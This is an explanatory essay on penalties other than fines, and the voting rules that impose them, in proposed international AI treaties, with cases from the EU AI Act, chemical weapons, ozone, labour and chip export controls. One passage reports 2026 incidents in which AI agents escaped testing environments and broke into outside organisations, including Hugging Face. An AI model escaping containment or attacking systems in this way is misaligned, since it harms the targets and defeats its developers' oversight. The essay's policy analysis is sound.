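# Penalties Other Than Fines, and the Votes That Impose Them, in International Agreements on AI Development

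## What an AI agreement would have to enforce, and why fines are not enough

An international agreement on AI development is a treaty in which states accept limits on how they, and the companies on their territory, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. No such treaty was in force at the end of 2026. There were only drafts and proposals, most of them published since 2023 by researchers and campaigners. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of these proposals, gives the usual reasons for wanting a treaty on top of national laws: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance requires several countries; harm from AI can cross borders; and competing states may neglect safety.

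An AI treaty needs an enforcement chapter that sets out what happens when a party (a state that has accepted the treaty) or a developer (an organisation that trains frontier models) breaks the rules, and who decides. Non-fine sanctions take away something other than money, such as access to chips, access to a market, or rights under the treaty.

The main proposals differ a good deal in ambition:

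- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a coalition under the United States and China that bans large training runs and some kinds of research.
- Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which models above a set size face mandatory audits and a network of AI safety institutes can order a pause.
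- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a worldwide cap on training, with a multinational consortium to develop the larger models.
- Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would move larger models into a joint laboratory and ban the very largest.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention that draws its lines at "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk.
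- Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, in a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their markets only to companies that meet common safety requirements.

### The duties, and who could break them

Most of the drafts base their limits on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute runs on physical chips from a small number of suppliers, so outsiders may be able to count it. The proposed limits vary widely. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. The MIRI draft prohibits training above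 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards.

These thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the choice among them determines how many violators there can be. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their draft would prohibit training it, but it falls below PauseAI's compute threshold. Any threshold will also have to be lowered over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil provide for a review at least once a year; Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such thresholds, think revisions may be needed every couple of months. A training run that was lawful when it started could therefore be over the limit by the time it ends, and the enforcement chapter needs a rule for that case.

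The second common duty is for parties to declare the AI chips on their territory, because a limit on compute does little without a count of the chips. The agreement's staff track new chips from the factory, and inspections check the declarations. Scher and colleagues would combine challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) with supply-chain records, data on power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Under such rules, failing to declare a data centre or refusing inspectors entry is a breach even if no one has shown what the chips were computing. Restrictions on research are harder to police. The MIRI draft would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. Its checks on research include interviews and whistleblowers, because a new algorithm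 may not show up in data on power consumption.

A state can break these duties itself, for instance by running a secret training project in a military facility. A developer can break them against its state's wishes, by hiding a training run or splitting it between sites. In that case the government is the natural enforcer, since it has police and courts, and a penalty on the whole country would punish the wrong party unless the government had been careless. A state can also act through a nominally private developer by supplying the chips, signing the contracts or deliberately ignoring the violation. Outsiders may be unable to tell for months whether a company is defying its government or obeying it. The best available test is probably how the government responds once it has the evidence.

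The events of 2026 showed that a breach can happen without anyone ordering it. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reported that in July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Because nobody decides to commit such a breach, a penalty can help prevent it only by making developers more careful about containment beforehand.

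### Finding a breach and punishing it

The drafts divide responsibilities differently, but most treaties with serious enforcement have some version of the same three bodies. The full group of parties controls the agreement and can amend it. A secretariat, the permanent technical staff, checks compliance and may recommend penalties. A council, a smaller group of parties, votes on the penalties.

Detecting a breach means establishing facts, such as whether a site ran more than 10²⁴ FLOP and who controlled it, which engineers can do if they have access. Penalising the breach is a decision for governments, which also have to consider trade, alliances and their own developers. An agreement can do one of these well and fail at the other. The European Union, for example, legally requires developers to report serious incidents and has officials to receive the reports, but Virkkunen told ECO that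 the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Voting rules are meant to prevent the opposite failure, in which a breach is proven but not penalised.

Suppose a council has fifteen members and needs a qualified majority of ten votes to make a decision. The secretariat reports that State A has trained a model above the limit and recommends that members stop selling it AI chips. Six members vote for the penalty, four allies of State A vote against it, and five members that depend on State A for trade abstain. Under ordinary approval, the penalty fails because it needs ten votes in favour and has only six. Under default approval, also known as reverse majority voting, the recommendation takes effect after a deadline, say thirty days, unless ten members vote against it. Only four did, so members must stop selling AI chips to State A.

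The members and their opinions are identical in both cases. Under ordinary approval, supporters of a penalty must find ten votes, so every abstention helps the accused, whereas under default approval the accused and its friends must find the votes to block the penalty. The drawback of default approval is that it gives more power to whoever writes the recommendation, because a mistaken one is also hard to stop.

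### Why fines fall short

No AI agreement has ever fined anyone, so the case against relying on fines rests mostly on reasoning. The first problem is that fines on states are hard to collect. A court can seize a company's bank account, but no comparable body can take money from a finance ministry. If a state refuses to pay, the other parties can suspend it, withhold what they owe it or stop trading with it, all of which are penalties other than fines. A fine on a state is therefore about as strong as the penalties for not paying it. Drafters could ask each party for a deposit on joining and deduct fines from that, but this works only until the deposit runs out, and the richest states would have to deposit a very large sum for losing it to hurt.

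A fine can also turn into a price. Call the expected gain from a forbidden training run *G*, the chance of detection and a fine *p*, and the fine *F*. For anyone who looks only at the money, the run pays whenever

*G* > *p* × *F*.

A developer with a turnover of €50 billion a year would pay €1.5 billion if it were fined 3% of that. If one breach in two ends in a fine, the expected cost of a breach is €750 million, which the developer can budget for as an operating expense. A government that expects a military lead from the model may not be deterred by a fine of any size. Raising the fine, *F*, helps only up to the point where the developer cannot pay. Cutting off chips or customers also lowers the gain from a breach, *G*, because a model is worth less if its owner cannot run it at scale or sell it.

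If a state wants a company to break the agreement, it can reimburse the company's fine through a subsidy, a tax break or a generous defence contract. If national authorities collect the fine, the state can repay the company with the same money. An agreement could forbid reimbursement, but checking compliance would require auditing the government's budget, including secret procurement, and few governments would allow that. A state can also replace chips that a company loses as a penalty, but only if it has chips to spare.

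Lastly, a fine does not remove the model. Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model, copy it, or use it to help build the next one. If the danger lies in the model's existence, paying the fine does not reduce that danger. The penalty then has to make the developer delete or seal the model, or cut off the hardware needed to run it. Deletion is hard to prove because a copy fits on a few disks, which is another reason for penalties to cover hardware.

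### The EU's AI Act as a test

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a working example, because it lets the same body impose both fines and a sanction other than fines. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

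The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so for any large developer the percentage sets the ceiling on the fine. A market restriction has no such ceiling. The developer loses its European sales for as long as the restriction lasts, and European businesses lose access to the model.

So far the Commission has asked questions, starting with its first formal information requests in late August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release; others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission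 asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's break-ins. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

In early December Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the information requests. Four months after the powers took effect, there was no public record of a fine or a market restriction on a general-purpose model. That is a short time for a case of this kind, but Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

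The Commission may also have to argue that the Act applies. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official answered, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. An agreement on AI development would have to cover testing too.

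### What speaks for fines

The first advantage of fines is that a regulator can scale them to the violation. It can set a fine anywhere between a token sum and the legal maximum, so it can penalize a chip declaration that arrives three weeks late. An embargo would be far too severe for a late declaration, and a council that has only heavy penalties will often impose none. Under the AI Act, according to Mondaq, a provider risks a fine for giving incorrect or misleading answers to an information request, long before regulators would consider removing its model.

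Fines should also be quicker to apply. A chip cut-off needs exporters, customs officers and cloud companies in several countries to act together, while a fine needs a decision and a bank transfer. Fines are also easier to reverse. If an appeal succeeds, the regulator can repay the money with interest, but it cannot undo a year without chips. The European record does not yet show that fines are quicker, though, because most of the time goes into establishing what happened, which takes as long for a fine as for a ban.

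Governments may find fines easier to vote for than other penalties, since the public keeps the product, but fining a foreign company is still politically difficult. Soares reports that when the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". That fine fell under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The US government would probably react more strongly to a European ban on an American frontier model, though nobody has yet seen how it would respond to one.

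All this supports fines for minor and procedural breaches by developers, in countries whose courts can collect them. It does not show that fines would work for a forbidden training run, a hidden data centre or the expulsion of inspectors. The EU is also a favourable case, because it has a single executive, courts that companies obey and a market they want, and under these rules it acts only against companies, not states. A government laboratory with nothing to sell in Europe would lose nothing if it were excluded from the market. Civil society groups in Brussels are asking for both kinds of penalty anyway. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that calls on EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

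### Where things stood at the end of 2026

There is one binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. LexBlog explains that it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified. Even if four more had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

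Even if it did, the convention would not limit frontier development. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party declares how it will deal with private companies, and the EU has said it will do so through the AI Act. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) says the exemptions for the private sector and national security will probably weaken the treaty, and notes that China took no part.

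The convention's enforcement is also weak. DataGuidance's *CoE Convention on AI* (2024) notes that it prescribes no specific penalties. Parties report within two years of joining, and a Conference of the Parties discusses problems, makes recommendations and helps to settle disputes amicably. The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the Council's basic principles, but a breach of the AI rules does not trigger that power. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, describes the Conference as neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. It uses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for the arrangement, meaning that the convention is binding in form but for now serves mostly as a signal.

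The newer texts are even weaker. In November 2026 Canada, France, Norway and several other governments joined ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he did not object to the contents, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

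Political interest was still growing. Twenty countries called for stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly in September, while the United States rejected any push to regulate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). After the American midterm elections, the EU renewed its effort for a global pact, Uuk writes, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*, Prime Minister Mark Carney said cooperation should achieve, "at a minimum", methods of monitoring and shared lessons on how to respond to incidents, but he did not list penalties.

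## Withdrawing the benefits of membership

An agreement's own bodies can withdraw the benefits of membership without outside help. They can take away a member's vote, remove it from a committee or stop its technical assistance. Lawyers have long disputed whether this counts as enforcement, because critics say international law is not really law if nobody can force a state to obey it. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) gave an influential answer.

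They accept, for the sake of argument, that a rule needs enforcement to count as law. They reject the critics' further assumptions that the enforcer must belong to the legal system and that enforcement must involve physical force. They think the critics took these assumptions from modern states, which have police and prisons. Medieval Iceland enforced its law without police, and the Church enforced its law by excommunicating people. They argue that most treaties work similarly, by denying a violator "the benefits of social cooperation and membership", which they call outcasting.

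Outcasting works only if members can withhold benefits of membership from one state while still enjoying them themselves. A smaller ozone hole or a lower risk of an AI catastrophe benefits everyone, including the violator. Hathaway and Shapiro conclude that a treaty with such shared benefits must also create private ones and attach them to membership. They also point out that a country can be too isolated to punish this way. Burma, their example in 2011, already faced so many sanctions that there was little left to withdraw.

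The arithmetic resembles that of a fine, with *G* again the expected gain from the breach and *p* the chance of detection and punishment. If the withheld benefits are worth *v* a year to the violator and the penalty lasts *T* years, the penalty outweighs the gain only if

*p* × *v* × *T* > *G*.

Even a long suspension therefore deters almost nobody if the suspended benefit is nearly worthless. The value *v* usually rises with the number of members, because a member loses more by being excluded from a large group than from a small one.

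The more a state contributes to an agreement, the more the other members also lose by shutting it out. In a World Trade Organization case over internet gambling, an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not done so when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. It bought 58.2% of its imports from the United States in 2007, so it had far more to lose than to gain from a quarrel.

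### From a public finding to expulsion

An agreement can impose seven main penalties with its own powers. In rising order of severity, they are:

| Measure | What the violator loses | What the agreement loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding of a breach | Reputation, and the chance to deny the facts | Little, unless the finding is wrong or exposes a secret source |
| Special reporting duties | Staff time and some secrecy | Staff time for checking the reports |
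| Loss of technical help | Training, equipment or money | Contact with the local officials who could prevent the next breach |
| Loss of committee seats | Early information and influence over drafts | The member's expertise |
| Loss of vote | A say over rules, budgets and penalties | Some legitimacy for decisions made without that member |
| Suspension of all membership rights | All of the above, and shared data and services | Most goodwill, and inspections too if the duties lapse with the rights |
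| Expulsion | Every benefit, but also every duty | The legal right to inspect, and any further penalty of its own |

Unlike the other penalties, expulsion releases the violator from the rules. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights lost jurisdiction over anything Russia did from then on. Similarly, a country with large data centres that was expelled from an AI agreement would no longer have a duty to admit inspectors.

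The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids expulsion. Its members can suspend a violator's rights, but the violator still has to declare its weapons and accept inspections. An AI agreement could copy the ban on expulsion almost word for word. The ban would not stop a state from withdrawing, so the agreement would also need a long notice period for withdrawal, during which inspections continue.

Withdrawing inspection rights is a poor penalty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in June 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but by then neither could properly check whether the other was doing so.

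### Syria's vote on chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, has suspended a member's rights once. In April 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. That July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to resolve the open questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

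On 21 April 2021 the full membership voted to suspend Syria. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Syria itself voted against the motion, as did Russia, China and Iran. The Convention requires two thirds of those voting for or against, and the motion got 85%. However, only 45% of the 193 members voted for it, so it would have failed under a rule that counted the whole membership.

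The penalty was light and unlikely to change the conduct of a government that had used sarin on its own population. Syria lost its vote, the right to stand for the Executive Council and the right to hold office in the organisation, according to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). Quinn and Masterson (2021) noted in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that this was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997.

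Syria did not change course after the suspension. According to a United Nations briefing, the OPCW tried from that month to arrange the next round of talks in Damascus about Syria's declaration, but Syria refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts. The talks resumed only on 30 October 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years, according to the United Nations' *‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist in Syria’s Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents*. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it, since Syria had obstructed the OPCW before. Inspections of two research sites continued despite the suspension.

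In November 2023 the members went further and adopted collective measures to restrict chemical transfers to Syria, which 48 countries had proposed (OPCW, 2023). Brazil complained to the Security Council that most members had voted against the decision, abstained or stayed away, and that the organisation was losing its tradition of consensus. Russia, which had just failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, called the organisation a weapon of Western states. A state can lose its seat in an ordinary election without any finding of a breach, so an AI agreement with an elected council would have this informal penalty from the start.

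The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 finally changed Syria's behaviour. The new government let in OPCW teams and handed over boxes of documents. In May 2026 the teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Nineteen of the 26 problems that the staff had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open. The inspectors had been right to doubt the declaration, but neither their doubts nor the suspension had made Assad disclose the weapons.

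Restoring Syria's rights was also awkward. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain them once it had completed every measure the Council had demanded. By late May 2026 it had not completed any, and nobody wanted to keep punishing a cooperative government for its predecessor's conduct. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had already given members a way to avoid the condition. It let the Executive Council decide in light of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, as Taha (2026) reported in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. An AI agreement should probably give its council this discretion from the outset and require it to publish its reasons.

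### Russia and the ozone rules

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, takes a gentler approach. A committee of ten parties hears cases brought by a country struggling to comply, another party, or the secretariat, and tries to find an amicable solution. It then makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all parties, which can provide assistance, issue cautions, or suspend rights and privileges.

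Russia was the hardest early case. In 1992 it accounted for about 10% of world production of the main controlled chemicals, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office. In May 1995 it announced that it would miss the 1 January 1996 phase-out deadline. It asked for up to five more years, money, and no new restrictions on its exports. The committee treated the announcement as a self-report. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) calls this step bold because Russia had not formally asked for the procedure.

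The committee sent its draft to the December 1995 meeting without Russia's agreement on monitoring and trade, and the parties adopted it largely intact over Russia's objections. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the chemicals only to certain former Soviet states, which could not resell them. It also required annual progress reports and recommended international aid, to be paid on condition that Russia settled any questions about its reports with the committee. The main funder, the Global Environment Facility, also wanted the committee's endorsement before funding ozone projects in countries under the procedure.

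Russia was in breach in 1996, as expected, and later missed its agreed targets for 1999 and 2000. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia closed its production of CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals, on 20 December 2000, with help from a special international funding programme. This was almost five years after the deadline, about the length of the extension Russia had originally requested. The parties never formally granted that extension, so they kept the right to review the case every year and to make aid depend on what they found.

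It is hard to say how much of this was due to the procedure. Werksman notes that Russia had met its earlier targets only because its industry had collapsed, and the later closure depended on foreign money. The procedure did produce information, and by 1997 Russia was reporting its suppliers, customers and conditions of delivery. Russia also stayed in the treaty, partly because it depended on the goodwill of richer members and partly because the Protocol restricts trade with non-members.

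### Labour and wildlife

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which employers and unions vote alongside governments, has a broader power. Under Article 33 of its constitution, its governing body can recommend whatever action it thinks wise when a member ignores a commission of inquiry. The ILO first used this power against Myanmar in 2000, after a commission had found widespread forced labour. It had already cut off technical help to Myanmar the year before, except for help to end forced labour, and that exception is worth copying. Under Article 33, it then asked governments, employers and unions to make sure that their dealings with Myanmar did not support forced labour.

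Under pressure, Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a complaints procedure for victims in 2007. The ILO lifted its last restrictions in 2013, after the generals had handed power to a nominally civilian government. In June 2025, four years after a new coup, it applied Article 33 to Myanmar again. It had applied the same article to Belarus in June 2023 for suppressing independent unions, nineteen years after a commission had told Belarus what to change. An AI agreement that moved as slowly as the Belarus case would impose its first penalty long after the forbidden model was obsolete.

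CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, moves faster because it can cut off valuable trade. Its Standing Committee can recommend that all parties stop commercial trade with a country in the species the convention covers, for example because the country has not filed annual reports for three years. The recommendation is not binding, but parties generally follow it. In March 2023 the secretariat announced such a suspension against Mexico, which had not done enough to stop illegal fishing that was killing the vaquita, a small and nearly extinct porpoise. It lifted the suspension the following month, after Mexico produced an acceptable plan. A trade suspension can evidently get a government to produce a plan within weeks, but that was too little time to check whether fewer vaquitas were dying.

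### Help or punishment

These cases bear on a debate among scholars of international law in the 1990s. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties and rarely breach them deliberately. Breaches more often occur because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the staff or money to comply, or the change takes longer than the deadline allows. If so, punishment is a poor remedy, because it is hard to organise and apply fairly and does not supply the missing staff or money. Chayes and Chayes recommended reporting, clarification, technical help and persistent questioning. This managerial approach still involves pressure, because governments want to remain members in good standing.

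George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that the high rate of compliance proves little. States tend to sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway, so they have no reason to break them. A treaty is deep, in their terms, if it requires a large departure from what states would otherwise do. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while the others comply, and the stronger the punishment has to be. In the formula above, depth raises *G*, so *p*, *v* or *T* has to rise as well. Punishment may therefore be rare in existing treaties only because those treaties are shallow.

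Russia's ozone case is the best evidence here for the managerial side, because the government said it wanted to comply but lacked the means. Even so, the parties made the aid conditional and restricted exports. Syria under Assad supports the reply better, because no amount of technical assistance would have persuaded it to declare weapons it meant to keep.

An AI agreement would face both unintended and deliberate breaches. A small country that cannot count its chips needs trained inspectors, and a developer whose agent escapes during a test needs better containment. But advice will not change the mind of a government that secretly trains a model above the limit. How often governments do this depends on where the limit is set. If the agreement allowed every training run its members had already planned, they would all comply for a while, but that would not show whether the penalties worked.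 A cap well below what the leading developers want would require deep cooperation, so the reply by Downs and his colleagues is more relevant there.

### What an AI agreement could offer and withhold

Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW supports the peaceful use of chemistry and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports nuclear power, partly to attract members. They suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way. Whether losing a benefit could also serve as a penalty depends on whether the benefit can be withdrawn and whether withdrawing it would make the violator more dangerous.

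Supervised compute, meaning time in data centres that the agreement's staff monitor, is easy to withdraw because the operator can close an account in minutes. Losing it would matter a great deal to a country with no large data centres of its own, but very little to the United States or China. A country that loses access could also turn to unsupervised machines.

Access to tested models can similarly be withdrawn, provided that members use them on a remote server. Weights cannot be recalled once members have copies. Countries with the strongest developers would again lose least.

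Cutting off a state's access to shared safety research is a bad penalty. Papers and code are easy to copy, so a suspended state would probably get them from a friendly government. If the cutoff did work, a government already running a forbidden project would run it with worse safety methods. The agreement could bar the violator's officials from directing joint projects but still let the state receive the results.

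The leading states would care most about having a say in setting the thresholds, which determine which models their own developers may train. At the review intervals proposed so far, a state that lost its vote for two years could miss between two and a dozen revisions. An AI agreement could give the leading AI states more to lose by reserving council seats for them, much as the IAEA guarantees 13 of the 35 seats on its board to countries with advanced nuclear technology. This would work only if the agreement allowed the other members to suspend a reserved seat.

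Losing its vote may not deter a government that rejects the current threshold, because it may not care about the next one. If the United States or China lost its vote, it could also declare that it no longer recognised rules made in its absence. The best use of suspension against either country would probably be to keep it from voting on its own case, and the pressure to stop a forbidden project would have to come from elsewhere. The same penalties could do considerable harm to the many countries that would depend on the agreement for compute and models, but those countries are also the least likely to train a frontier model in secret.

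## Cutting off chips, computing power and markets

A government that does not mind losing its vote may still need foreign chips, chipmaking machines and customers. Six penalties target those needs, and they differ mainly in how soon the violator feels them and whether they affect the chips and models it already has.

| Penalty | Who has to act | When the violator feels it | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
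| No new AI chips | Chip companies and customs officers in a few countries | Over years, as old chips wear out | Smuggling, renting, domestic chips |
| No chip-making machines or servicing | The machines' makers and their governments | After years for machines, probably sooner for servicing | Stockpiled parts, domestic machines |
| No rented computing power | Data-centre operators in many countries | As soon as operators close the accounts | Front companies, many small rentals |
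| Chips switched off | The host state, or whoever holds a remote switch | At once | Expelling inspectors, hidden chips |
| Import ban on AI services | Governments of the main markets | As customers leave | Resellers, relabelled products |
| No access to leading models | The developers | At once, unless it already has the weights | Proxy accounts, openly released models |

### New chips

AI chips are easy to withhold because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them. Two or three companies dominate the specialized memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the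 nuclear trade, where each of the goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

A council's decision to stop chip sales would have little effect unless the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands carried it out. Taiwan poses a problem because most states do not recognise it and it could probably not join the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. A chip cut-off would need a similar side agreement, which negotiators would have to conclude before the first case arose.

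Article VI of the MIRI draft, published in November 2025, has the most precise provisions on chip sales. No party may sell or transfer AI chips, or the machines that make them, unless the agreement's technical staff authorise and track the transfer. The article sets a presumption of approval for chip sales within and between parties, and a presumption of denial for sales of chips or machines to anyone outside the agreement.

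Because every sale needs an authorisation, the staff could stop deliveries to a violator by refusing to authorise the next sale. Article V requires 14 days' notice of each transfer, so they could refuse before the chips ship. Drafters who want to use this as a penalty should specify that a finding of breach reverses the presumption, so that the violator is treated as an outsider until the council decides otherwise.

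A chip ban is slow, however. Suppose chips last *L* years and a country's stock is evenly spread by age. After *t* years without deliveries, the share of its chips still working is

1 − *t*/*L*.

If *L* is five years, the country would still have 80% of its chips after the first year, and probably more, since AI companies have bought most of their chips recently. It would fall behind countries that kept buying newer chips, but it could still train AI models.

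Such comparisons usually use the H100, one of Nvidia's older chips, as the unit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in their draft. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, 1,000 H100s would need 12 days, too short a time for an export ban to interrupt the run. Export controls also tend not to affect chips that are already installed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* describes guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. BIS told legitimate data-centre operators that for the time being they need not stop using or servicing what they already had.

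### Machines for making chips

Article VI is stricter about chipmaking machines. Even a sale between two parties to the agreement needs the consensus of the Executive Council, the draft's governing body, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many years. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

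This difference also changes who needs the votes. A sale of chips goes ahead unless somebody objects, but a sale of machines needs the consent of every council member. A single member could therefore cut off a violator's supply of machines without any formal penalty. A member could also block a rival's purchases for commercial reasons and claim a diversion risk, though requiring written reasons would help a little.

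In 2023, the United States extended its controls on chip-making equipment to more kinds of machine and to 21 countries besides China and Macau. It also refined its restrictions on Americans who support advanced chip production in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a 2023 article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggests that part of the aim was to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions. Machine makers in those countries could otherwise have taken the business.

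Refusing to service a violator's chipmaking machines probably works faster than refusing to sell it new ones. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and visits from the maker's engineers, and without them a factory's output should start to fall well before the machine is due for replacement. The violator can prepare by hoarding parts and training its own technicians, and a long public debate before the vote would give it time to do so.

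### What American controls have done to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. These controls are the best evidence of what a chip ban does, although they are not a penalty for breaking an agreement.

American export controls on AI chips have changed often. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. These exports could not exceed half of what the supplier shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff. By 11 May the bureau had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Those figures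 come from a committee of the House of Representatives, as reported in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

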